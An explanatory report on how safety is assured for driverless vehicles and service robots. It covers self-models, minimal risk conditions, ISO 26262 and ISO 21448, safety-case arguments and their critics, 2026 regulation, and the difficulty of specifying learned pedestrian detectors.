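# Safety assurance for driverless vehicles and robots that model themselves and others

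## How driverless vehicles and service robots decide, and how they can be unsafe

A driverless vehicle is a car, van, truck or shuttle that travels on public roads with nobody steering it and nobody on board who has to be ready to take over. A service robot is a robot that does useful work for people outside factory production, such as carrying parcels along a pavement or taking meals to hospital wards. The two come from different industries and fall under different standards, but they raise the same safety problem. Both move through spaces that people also use, and both choose their movements using an internal model of themselves and their surroundings, which can be wrong.

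The *automated driving system* is the part of the vehicle that does the driving. The EU's approval rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define it as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

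SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale of automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2 a human still drives, with help. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system provides its own fallback and does not rely on a human driver to respond, according to Standardland's *Level 4 ADS*. One example in the ISO/SAE International version of the same text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is a ride-hailing vehicle that works without a driver inside a fixed area. Waymo opened driverless taxis of this kind to the public in 2020.

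The fixed area is part of the vehicle's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions its designers built it for. The domain can also restrict weather, time of day and traffic, so a taxi may be fit for a mapped city centre in rain but not in snow. Nobody has built a Level 5 system, which would have no such limits.

Regulators are preparing for larger numbers of these vehicles. The EU has allowed them since 2022 but capped each type at 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission moved to lift the cap in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), beginning with cars that park themselves. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules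 allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to defend their systems with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The rules did not take effect on adoption. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft, and the rules will not apply in countries that notify their disagreement.

### One decision at a crossing

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres from a pedestrian crossing, and a woman on the pavement is walking towards the crossing. The car's software has well under a second to decide whether to slow down.

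*Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues, 2017) describes how a car makes such a decision. The design is based partly on Stadtpilot, an urban driving project at the Technical University of Braunschweig. It is modular, meaning that separate pieces of software each do one job and pass a defined result to the next.

The chain begins with sensors. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) cover the street, while other instruments measure the car's rotation, steering angle and battery charge. Software then picks features out of the raw data, groups them into objects and tracks each object. It records the woman as an object with a type, a position and a velocity. Because the sensors are mounted on the car, they measure her movement relative to it, and the software has to correct for the car's own motion to find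 hers. An error in the car's estimate of its own speed or rotation therefore causes an error in its estimate of her movement.

Next the car places itself on a map. The map can supply what the cameras miss, such as a crossing whose paint has worn away, but it may also be out of date. Ulbrich and colleagues separate a description of the scene based only on perception from one that includes map data, because if a car uses its map to interpret the street, that interpretation is not independent evidence that the map is correct.

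The software must now predict where the woman and the car will be. She is four metres from the car's path, and at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second she will reach it in about 2.9 seconds. The car, at its present speed, will reach the crossing at about the same time, though she may stop at the kerb. Software can improve such predictions by assuming that people and vehicles tend to keep to lanes and paths. Ulbrich and colleagues use this assumption but warn that the system must also keep its original tracking results, or it may drive into somebody who is not following the rules.

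The vehicle then plans in layers, with the route already set. A tactical layer selects what matters in the scene, decides to give way and tells the layer below to aim for a stop in lane, short of the crossing. The lower layer generates several possible trajectories towards that target, scores each with a cost function (a formula that penalises such things as harsh braking) and picks the best. Controllers turn the next point on that trajectory into a steering angle and a brake pressure.

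Whether this works depends on the road surface as well as on the woman. If the brakes engage half a second after the decision, about 33 metres remain, and stopping within them takes a steady deceleration of roughly 2.9 metres per second squared. On dry asphalt, that is firm braking but not an emergency stop. If ice limits the tyres to 2 metres per second squared, the car reaches the crossing at about 28 km/h. (These numbers are illustrative.) Even if the software detected the woman and predicted her path perfectly, the car would still hit her because the software had overestimated the tyres' grip.

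The machine's decision depends on two models. The *self-model* is its representation of its own shape, motion, position, health, abilities and limits. The *model of others* is its representation of what the surrounding people and vehicles are and what they will do. Both models are spread along the decision-making chain, and neither has to be in a single file or module.

The software uses the self-model to correct for the car's own motion, locate the car, and determine which manoeuvres are possible. Ulbrich and colleagues call part of this model "self representation" and distinguish it from self-monitoring. Self-monitoring records the state of individual components, for instance that one radar has stopped sending data. Self-representation links these records, so that the planner could infer from the radar failure that the car can no longer check for traffic from the left. The controllers also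 send information up to the planner, which may choose a lane with better friction if the car slips more than it should.

The software builds its model of others by starting with a tracked object and adding a type, a likely path and a judgement about who will give way. Early mistakes are hard to correct. If the software has classified a woman as a signpost, the planner has no basis for predicting that she will step into the road.

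### Learned components and end-to-end networks

Nobody can write rules that pick out every pedestrian in every camera image, so developers train a neural network on many labelled examples. The result is a *learned component*, which is software that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A modular car can contain several learned components alongside conventional code.

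Some developers go further and train a single network end to end. The network takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or steering and brake commands, and training adjusts the whole network to drive well. Developers don't have to specify where detecting the woman ends and deciding to brake for her begins.

In a modular car, a tester can inspect the data passed between stages and find out whether the detector missed the woman or the predictor predicted that she would wait. But each stage passes on only the information its designers chose to include. If they left out which way a pedestrian is facing, the planner can't use it. An end-to-end network can use such cues without anyone specifying them, but its self-model and model of others may then exist only implicitly in its internal numbers, with no labelled value for "available grip" or "predicted path" that a tester could check. Developers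 can train the network to report such quantities as extra outputs, though it takes further work to show that the reported values are the ones that drive the decision.

### Where the machine goes when it cannot continue

A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks the machine's state or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback. In the Braunschweig design, Ulbrich and colleagues call this component execution monitoring. It compares what the car does with what it planned and has final authority to switch off modules or the whole system. Switching off is not enough at 50 km/h, because a Level 4 car still has to bring itself to a stop somewhere safe.

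The European Commission defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. This definition leaves open whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane has reached one. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the vehicle can reach with all its current faults, including any in the automated driving system. The *expected* condition is the best that vehicle could reach on that road if its driving system were working.

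If the driveshaft breaks, no driver, human or automated, could bring the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is both attainable and expected. The attainable action and the expected one differ if a deer hits the car and destroys critical sensors. The wheels and brakes still work and the shoulder may be clear, but the system cannot confirm that it is, so it stops in the lane. Under the Stanford proposal, that stop may be the best available action, but it is still a failure because the system's own limits kept a drivable car in traffic.

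The argument for the split is that Level 4 loses its meaning without it. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system reaches, then every system that stops has reached it, and a crude design that always stops in its lane counts as Level 4. The boundary is hard to draw, however, and the proposal itself raises the question of whether a brake actuator belongs to the driving system or to the car. The distinction still seems worth having because it prevents a developer from lowering the standard by building a less capable machine.

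All of this depends on the self-model, because a car can respond only to problems it detects. For example, the EU's 2026 rules for self-parking cars require a car to go straight to a minimal risk condition when it sustains "recognised damage". Unrecognised damage does not trigger this requirement. The car may continue if it only appeared to leave its operational design domain because of a brief positioning error and has then confirmed that it was inside.

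For a service robot, stopping is often easier, though not always safer. A pavement robot does little harm if it stops beside a wall, but it becomes an obstacle if it stops halfway across a road. Someone needs to plan for that beforehand.

### Broken, or not good enough

In general use, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* combines the probability of that harm with its severity. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also defines both terms, but according to the glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, it counts a potential source of harm as a hazard only if malfunctioning behaviour causes it.

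The standard therefore deals with faults. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The deer strike leaves the car with a fault, and a software bug would too, since faults are not limited to hardware. If the sensor that counts a delivery robot's wheel turns fails and sends a constant zero, the robot's software registers it as standing still while it rolls towards a kerb.

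A car can be unsafe even when every part works as its makers built it. If low sun shines into the camera, the detector may miss a pedestrian in the glare, and the car won't brake. This is a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that the design is not good enough for the situation. A delivery robot can have one too. If its planner relies on people stepping aside when it approaches, the robot may run into a blind man who doesn't know it is there, even though its motors, sensors and code all work as designed.

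ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", deals with this second kind of danger. ISO (2022) locates the insufficiency either in the specification, which states what the system should do, or in the performance of the parts that carry it out. The robot's rule about people stepping aside is a specification problem, while the car's blindness in glare is more likely a performance problem. In the 2019 forerunner, ISO (2019) expressly excluded faults that ISO 26262 already covered. A developer needs to address both kinds of danger, because ISO (2022) says in the introduction to the current standard that acceptable safety depends on the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies.

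EU law makes much the same distinction, using the term "operational safety" for safety when there are no faults. The European Commission defines risk as *unreasonable* if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than it would be with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This comparison is hard to make in practice, but it does not require that a driverless vehicle never cause harm.

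Learned components make it harder to distinguish faults from insufficiencies. When conventional code misbehaves, an engineer can compare it with its intended behavior and call the difference a bug. When a trained detector misses a pedestrian in glare, it usually hasn't violated a written rule, because no rule covers that image. Its errors therefore tend to count as insufficiencies, and there may be no broken part to find and replace.

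This affects both of the usual ways of checking a machine. *Verification* checks whether the system meets its specification. *Validation* checks whether it does what people need, and is safe enough, in the conditions where they will use it. The delivery robot could pass verification because it followed its rule about people stepping aside. Only validation with people who do not step aside would expose the mistake. If a detector has no complete specification, verification can check less of its behavior, and no validation test can fully reproduce the world in which it will operate.

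## What a safety case claims and how its argument is built

No set of tests covers everything a driverless vehicle will meet, so a developer has to set out, in a *safety case*, its reasons for thinking that its tests and everything else it knows are enough. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition that ties a safety case to a given application in a given environment, so a case for a shuttle in a hospital car park does not cover the same shuttle on a fast main road.

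A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the shuttle will stop before it hits a person standing 10 metres ahead". *Evidence* is what the developer offers to support the claim, such as the records of 400 braking tests. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the two, and it must include a reason why tests in a dry car park support a claim about wet streets. An *assumption* is something the case relies on without proving it, such as that the operator will replace worn tyres. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, or the step from its evidence to the claim. For example, if every braking test used an adult-sized dummy, the developer has not yet given a reason to think the shuttle will stop for children, although it may well do so.

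Larger cases are structured as a tree. The developer breaks the top claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, thinks the evidence and the reasoning that connects the claims need different kinds of scrutiny. Assessing the evidence is a matter of knowledge, of what the tests justify anyone in believing about the vehicle, while assessing the reasoning is a matter of logic, because the smaller claims, if true, should guarantee the larger one.

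### A case for one shuttle

Imagine an eight-seat shuttle that runs for two kilometres between a railway station and a hospital, partly along a pedestrianised street. It goes no faster than 20 km/h and runs only in daylight, without snow or ice. The top claim is that it is acceptably safe to carry passengers on this route with no driver. The developer argues for it from five premises:

- The developer has found the hazards.
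- The design reduces each hazard to an acceptable level.
- The evidence is sound.
- The shuttle stays within its operational design domain.
- Nobody changes the shuttle or its route without revisiting the case.

To find hazards, a developer using the York method lists the points where the vehicle has to make a decision. At each one, the developer compares the real situation with the vehicle's model of it, then considers the possible actions. If a man is in the shuttle's path and the shuttle hasn't detected him, carrying on means a collision. If the shuttle detects a person who isn't there, it may stop suddenly and a cyclist may run into the back of it. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example of a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who doesn't exist. Hazards like this are easy to overlook because the vehicle acted cautiously.

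Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, and that a scenario nobody identified will have no mitigation. Rushby mentions hearing of a scenario set in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half needed 5,287. The figures are second-hand, but with anything like that distribution, a developer could write a long list and still miss half the accidents. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that the search was thorough and that the shuttle's general behaviour, such as slowing down when it is unsure, covers much of what the search missed.

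Simple engineering can support part of the second premise. Suppose the shuttle's brakes engage half a second after detection and slow it at 3 metres per second squared, since anything harder might throw a passenger out of a seat. The shuttle then needs about 8 metres to stop from 20 km/h, or about 3.5 metres if the developer limits it to 12 km/h in the pedestrianised street. But reducing hazards one at a time does not necessarily make the whole vehicle safe. A measure against one hazard can make another worse, as when a more sensitive detector causes more needless stops. Small risks also add up, so the case needs a limit on the total risk. If there are 50 hazards and each injures somebody once in 1,000 years of service, one shuttle will injure somebody about every 20 years, and a fleet of 20 will do so about once a year.

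Doubts about evidence usually arise because what the engineers tested differs from what will carry passengers. The street may have been simulated, the software may have been last month's version, or the pedestrians may have been volunteers who knew about the test. Mathematical proof has the same weakness. Rushby points out that formal verification shows that one model agrees with another. Someone still has to show that the first model matches the real machine, that the second captures what the machine is for, and that the proved version is the one in use. York's AMLAS and the standard ISO/PAS 8800 give separate guidance for learned components, which often lack a complete specification.

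The claim about the operational design domain is partly circular, because the shuttle has to notice that it is leaving its domain, and fog may blind the camera it uses to judge the fog. Conditions can also move outside the domain during a trip, for instance if hail starts when the shuttle is halfway along the street. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require a separate claim that the vehicle remains sufficiently safe outside its defined context, which may be achievable for a slow shuttle.

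The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the premise about controlled changes matters. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain manoeuvres. According to Rushby, Boeing first designed it to act only when both the angle of the airflow and the g-force passed a limit. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS in routine flight. Any reasoning that had supported the first design did not carry over to the second. Rushby was writing before the investigations into the two fatal crashes had finished, but as far as he knew, the software had met its requirements.

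A learned component makes this harder. If engineers retrain the shuttle's detector to recognise people under umbrellas, its response to pushchairs may also change, and they can't tell from inspecting the network which old test results are still valid. They can rerun every test, which is expensive, or rerun a subset and justify their selection.

Even if all five premises are true, the top claim doesn't follow, because they don't rule out an attacker who takes control of the shuttle through a software update. *Assurance 2.0*, a framework that Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, includes *side claims* to address this problem. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes these as extra claims that justify a step in the reasoning. Here the side claim would be that the five premises together are enough to establish the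 top claim, and the possible attack is a defeater for it.

Doubt also accumulates on the way up the tree. If the developer is 95% confident in each of five premises and the doubts are independent, its confidence that all five are true is about 77%. If the doubts are not independent, that figure can be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

### What "acceptably safe" can mean

The York guidance assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Hawkins and colleagues explain that it is hard to define because people may not tolerate the same risk from a machine as from a person, and because autonomy introduces new risks while removing old ones. Three standards are in common use.

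The first standard is the *absence of unreasonable risk*, which means that society has good reason to accept whatever risk remains. The second requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as a *careful and competent human driver*, who is sober, pays attention and obeys the rules. The third and loosest requires the vehicle to be safer than the *average* driver, an average that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

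Suppose that on comparable streets average drivers injure 10 people per 10 million kilometres, and careful and competent drivers injure 6. A shuttle that injures 8 over the same distance would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful and competent one.

Suppose a second shuttle injures only 5 people, fewer than either group of human drivers. Three of the five are wheelchair users, whom human drivers on these streets hardly ever hit. The developer knows that the shuttle's detector often misses people sitting low down and that a cheap extra sensor would mostly fix this. Most people would call that risk unreasonable even though this shuttle injures the fewest people.

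It is harder to say whether the first shuttle passes the test of unreasonable risk. It might pass under the European Commission's definition, which uses manually driven vehicles as the benchmark. Someone who thinks a machine shouldn't drive worse than a sober adult would fail it. "Unreasonable" doesn't specify a fixed level of risk, so a developer who uses the word in a top claim still needs to explain what would count as unreasonable.

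The choice of human drivers for comparison can also decide the result in advance. A shuttle that runs at 20 km/h in daylight will look very safe against a national average that includes country roads at night. The British government's draft safety principles, as the National Law Review (2026) summarises them, are meant to prevent this by requiring human data to come from comparable places and circumstances, and to represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. Under the draft, developers should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would rule out the shuttle that hits people in wheelchairs.

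The phrase "careful and competent" is also ambiguous. It can describe a rate of harm over millions of kilometres or conduct on one occasion. A shuttle that passes a school gate too fast without hitting anyone keeps its low rate of harm, but a careful driver would not have driven that way. A safety case probably needs both readings, because a fleet must drive a long way before its rate of harm is informative, and good conduct in a handful of tests is weak evidence about rare events.

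### How developers build a case and decide on a release

Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into eight stages. Applied to the shuttle, they come out roughly as follows:

1. Define what the shuttle does for itself, where it operates and which scenarios it will meet there. In a pedestrianised area it isn't enough to list "people", because the difference between children and adults affects safety.
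2. Identify the hazardous scenarios, using the comparison of reality, belief and action described above.
3. Write a "safe operating concept" that states how the whole vehicle must behave, such as how much distance it must keep. This can include a reduced domain, for example a lower speed limit when one sensor is out of action.
4. Turn those rules into requirements for the brakes, the detector and other subsystems, without losing their meaning on the way.
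5. Justify the design at each level of detail.
6. Look for failures that the design itself has introduced, such as a power supply shared by the main brakes and the backup.
7. Show that the shuttle recognises the edge of its domain, crosses it safely and has a strategy for being outside.
8. Verify that the shuttle meets its safety requirements, and justify the choice of tests.

At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a template for part of the argument. The developer may also have to return to an earlier stage, because a design review may turn up a hazard that the earlier search missed. The guidance stops at deployment and applies to one vehicle at a time, so it doesn't cover what an operator should do when 20 shuttles block the same junction.

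UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products first published in 2020, is much like a very long checklist for the finished safety case. It sets no numerical threshold for safety and prescribes no particular technology. Developers must address topics including perception, machine learning, maintenance and interactions with people, and explain why any item they leave out doesn't apply. The standard also lists common pitfalls and calls for independent assessment and continued measurement of whether the developer's claims hold after deployment. The lists are useful because engineers can learn from them about mistakes others have made and that they might not have thought of, but a developer can still respond to every item and handle some of them badly.

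*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's own method. Waymo takes the absence of unreasonable risk as its goal and sorts hazards into three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. It assesses whether the vehicle does well in aggregate and whether it behaves acceptably in individual events, which addresses both readings of "careful and competent". The company sets acceptance criteria, checks a version of the software against them before release and keeps checking in service. A separate part of the method is for assessing whether the argument and the evidence are credible.

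The later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), covers the decision to approve a new software release. Reviewers assess the candidate version's residual risk against criteria that include cybersecurity, collision-avoidance tests and predicted collision risk. The paper also describes how the company should govern the decision.

This is more than most developers have disclosed, and it shows how Waymo gets from test results to a decision. But the papers describe a method without giving the full evidence for any one release, so outsiders can judge whether the criteria are sensible but cannot check whether Waymo has met them. Waymo both chooses the criteria and judges its own compliance.

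### The charge of confirmation bias

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that its preparation had been fatally undermined by a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The people responsible treated the case largely as paperwork, left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, which probably caused the fire.

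Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a general version of this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, which is what hazard analysis is supposed to do.

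Assurance 2.0 is meant to bring that attitude into the safety case. Developers look for defeaters, write them into the case, and must either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. In the shuttle example, the case would list the use of only an adult-sized dummy as a defeater until somebody had tested a child-sized one. This improves on a format with no place for objections. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the driving-software company Wayve, favour the framework but list confirmation bias and the handling of defeaters among its unsolved problems. They propose a template that divides development into three phases and examines each under headings borrowed from factory quality control, such as people, methods and measurement. A template can keep a team from forgetting a topic, but a team that wants to launch can still write down only the defeaters it already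 knows how to answer.

The other reply is independent assessment, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. Independence seems to help only if the assessor has the time, the access and the authority to reject the case. Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them much shorter, so that the people who run the machine would read them.

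It is hard to establish whether safety cases make anything safer. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases explained how to write one and did not test whether writing one helped. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, but it got a new regulator and a new regime at about the same time, so any later improvement has several possible causes. Rushby points to airliner software, which he says has caused no crashes. That record is evidence that disciplined assurance works, but the discipline comes mostly from detailed guidelines such as DO-178C, not from free-form safety cases.

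Rushby offers a theoretical reason to expect a benefit, based on work by Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Peter Bishop. Suppose scrutiny of the design has made the developer 90% confident that the shuttle has no dangerous fault, and the shuttle then completes some number of trips without failure. If it does have a fault, a bad one would probably have caused a failure already, and a very mild one may not cause one for a long time. The worst case lies between these, and even then the chance of completing ten times as many further trips without failure is about 93%. Without that prior confidence, Rushby says, a record without failures gives only weak support for expecting another failure-free period of the same length.

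The calculation assumes that trips are independent and that conditions stay the same. Rushby expects lower prior confidence and some failures with self-driving cars. The result also depends on the evidence justifying the 90% confidence. If it justified only 50%, the guaranteed chance would fall to about 60%. A good safety case therefore lets a developer conclude more from the same test experience, but the developer will overestimate what that experience shows if the case is biased.

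### Who requires a safety case

The UN vehicle forum held two votes on 24 June 2026 because vehicle rules fall under two international agreements with different members. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour of the rules. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. In the other vote, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement that does not require members to recognise each other's approvals.

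The text under the 1958 agreement is draft UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month, but the formal United Nations notice gives the parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force when that period ends, probably at the end of January 2027.

The UN rules combine two of the standards discussed above. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and its driving must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft also includes an audited safety management system, several kinds of testing, and monitoring in service. It contained qualitative requirements, such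 as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no numerical performance thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle regulation documents, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the approach relies less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This gives manufacturers room for new designs and puts a heavy burden on the authority that has to judge the argument.

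Officials were already working on the gaps by the autumn. A British paper of 30 September (listed by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) covers mismatches in Regulation No. 185, where some requirements have no provision for assessing them. On 2 October, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, since investigators may struggle to find out why one crashed. The working party also prepared guidance for the forum's November session that includes advice on how to structure a safety case.

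In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, and adds that road safety should be better with automated vehicles than without them. The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. They cover topics such as predictable behaviour, emergency services and recognising the system's own limits. According to the National Law Review's account, the principles describe how a vehicle should drive and which comparisons are fair, but don't specify the form of the safety argument. A developer would need something very like a safety case to show that it meets the principles, though this is an inference.

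The United States voted for the UN rules but did not bind itself to adopt them. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective, and a safety case fits badly into that system. Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, took a different approach in July, and none of its steps obliges a developer to submit a safety case to the federal government. Hunton (2026), another law firm, reports that NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight vehicle standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility, and kept the power to authorise the robotaxi's operations in stages. NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for future performance standards.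 It is updating its voluntary guidance too and lists "Safety Case" as a possible chapter, but comments on the list are due to stay open until 31 July 2027. States can set their own conditions before a robotaxi service opens.

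## Learned components that have no written specification

The safety case for a driverless vehicle will need a claim such as "the detector finds every pedestrian in front of the vehicle". An engineer can't build a detector from this claim because it doesn't determine the correct output for any particular camera image. It is therefore not a *specification*, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check an implementation against. A person can usually tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, but nobody has been able to write down the rule that person uses.

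### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

The software receives a camera image as a grid of numbers. An engineer might try to define a pedestrian in that grid as an upright patch two to four times as tall as it is wide, with a small round area at the top and two narrow areas at the bottom that swing back and forth between images. Most people walking along a pavement would fit this definition.

A woman pushing a bicycle would not match the engineer's pattern for pedestrians, because from the side she and the bicycle form a single patch about as wide as it is tall, and the frame hides part of her legs. The engineer could add a second pattern for people pushing bicycles, but it would have to exclude riders, who move differently, and it still wouldn't cover people with prams or suitcases.

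A dinosaur costume hides a child's round head and legs and adds a tail. If the engineer loosens the pattern enough to include the child, it will probably also include bushes and rubbish bags.

A written definition of a pedestrian can also include things that are not people. The engineer cannot require swinging legs, because people sometimes stand still, and without that requirement a life-size photograph of a man on a bus shelter meets every condition. Requiring depth, which lidar can measure, excludes the photograph but not a shop mannequin on the pavement.

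More patterns won't fix this, because "pedestrian" means a person on foot, and that definition doesn't describe how a pedestrian looks to a camera. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) takes up a 2012 suggestion by Bernd Spanfelner and colleagues that this kind of perception may be impossible to specify even in principle. The 2017 paper cites psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also rely on examples. If that is right, training a network on examples may be the only way to build a pedestrian detector.

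### Where the ISO 26262 chain breaks

Under ISO 26262, engineers should be able to trace every piece of safety-related software back to the danger it guards against. The process is V-shaped. Engineers work down the left arm from requirements to code, and testers work up the right arm from the smallest unit to the whole system.

In a conventional function, an assessor can trace a line of code up to the hazard it addresses or across to its test. For example, one hazard is that the car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it. The team gives this hazard an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous work. It then sets the safety goal that the car must not brake hard without cause, and from this derives the requirement that the software must ignore any request for hard braking unless a second message confirms it within 50 milliseconds.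 The team assigns this requirement to one component, and a programmer writes the function. Testers send it confirmations after 49, 50 and 51 milliseconds, then test the component with the components around it.

Spanfelner's group noticed that this process assumes the left arm of the V specifies the component's behaviour completely. Salay and colleagues explain that developers can still do part of the tracing for a trained network. They can trace "identify pedestrians" up to the hazard of hitting one, and they can write careful requirements for the training data. Below that, there is only a set of labelled images, which is bound to be incomplete, and then the millions of numbers that training produced, and nobody can identify which of those numbers implement "including people who are pushing bicycles".

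Neural networks are also hard to verify on the right arm of the V model, where testing takes place. Training is not an independent check, even though the developer compares the network's outputs with correct answers thousands of times, because a network fitted to those answers tends to agree with them. Testers of conventional code also measure how much of it their tests have run. This measure means very little for a network, because a single image passes through nearly all of the code and brings the figure close to 100%. Salay and colleagues suggest measuring how well the data cover the possible situations instead.

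Salay and colleagues also checked which of the standard's software techniques still work for trained networks. Of the 75 techniques in its software part, 34 apply to individual units, and about 40% of those have no meaning for a trained network, such as the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes. Others carry over. For example, a tester can deliberately introduce faults by breaking connections in the network. They propose that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, so that developers of networks can achieve it in another way. They analysed the 2011 edition, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) continues this work, adapting the software part requirement by requirement and proposing new ones to fill gaps.

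Salay and colleagues would let the standard require conventional programming for safety functions that engineers can fully specify, and accept learning, under different requirements, for those they can't. That seems reasonable, since a pedestrian detector built without learning would probably be much worse and still not fully specified.

### The argument that replaces the specification

Without a specification, developers usually argue in four steps:

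1. The team turns the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable targets for the network. Performance targets limit how often it may be wrong, and robustness targets require it to keep working as pose, size, clothing and light vary.
2. The data represent the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.
3. The network meets the targets on *held-out data*, meaning images that played no part in its training.
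4. The component is therefore safe enough for its job.

Suppose the target is to miss a pedestrian in no more than 7% of images. A camera that takes ten images a second will take 40 images of a person who is four seconds away before the vehicle reaches them. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing that person in all 40 is 0.07 to the power of 40, which is practically zero. But if the network misses particular people because of what they are wearing, the same 7% could mean that it never detects 7 people out of every 100. Real networks fall somewhere in between, but successive images of a person look almost alike, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next. There should therefore be a target for sequences of images as well as one for single images.

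It is also unclear what the data should represent. If they match an average day on the street, they will contain very few children in costume, and the score will barely reflect how the network performs on Halloween. The team can add more examples of them, but then the overall score no longer estimates how often the network will fail on an average day. A careful team probably needs one data set that matches the street and another that concentrates on rare, dangerous cases.

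Average scores can hide those cases even when the data include them. Suppose a team tests a network on 10,000 held-out images of people. In 9,800 images the person is simply walking, and the network misses 98 of them, or 1%. In the other 200 the person is pushing a bicycle, and the network misses 80, or 40%. The overall miss rate is 1.8%, well within the 7% target, but the network is still dangerous to anyone pushing a bicycle.

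The team can prevent this by scoring each group separately, but only for groups it has thought of, and the rarest groups have the fewest images. A perfect score on 30 images of children in costume is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network that misses nearly 10% of such images would still get all 30 right about one time in 20. It is weaker still if the 30 images show only three children. Repeated testing also makes held-out data less informative, because a team that keeps adjusting the network until it passes starts to fit the network to the test data.

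Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion does not follow from the score alone. Salay and colleagues warn that the measured error rate is only an estimate and may differ from the rate in service. For functions with a high ASIL, they doubt that more or better training data alone could ever make the error rate low enough, so the rest of the vehicle has to tolerate errors. One option is to add a second detector with a different design and different training data, so that a disagreement reveals a possible miss. If each detector misses 1% of people and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person one time in 10,000. But if neither training set included costumes, the errors may not be independent, and both detectors may miss the same child in a costume.

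### Partial specifications

Engineers can write a partial specification of a pedestrian even when they can't write a complete one. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet (2.74 metres) tall, so the software can discard any taller "pedestrian" as a false detection. It can use other physical limits in a similar way, since people don't hover above the ground or move 15 metres in a tenth of a second.

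A second kind of partial specification is an *invariance*, a requirement that a certain change to the input should not change the answer. If a detector finds a woman in an image, it should also find her in a mirrored or slightly darker copy. Testers can check this without labels, because they only compare the network's two answers. For some networks and properties, they can also prove mathematically that the property holds for every input in a given range.

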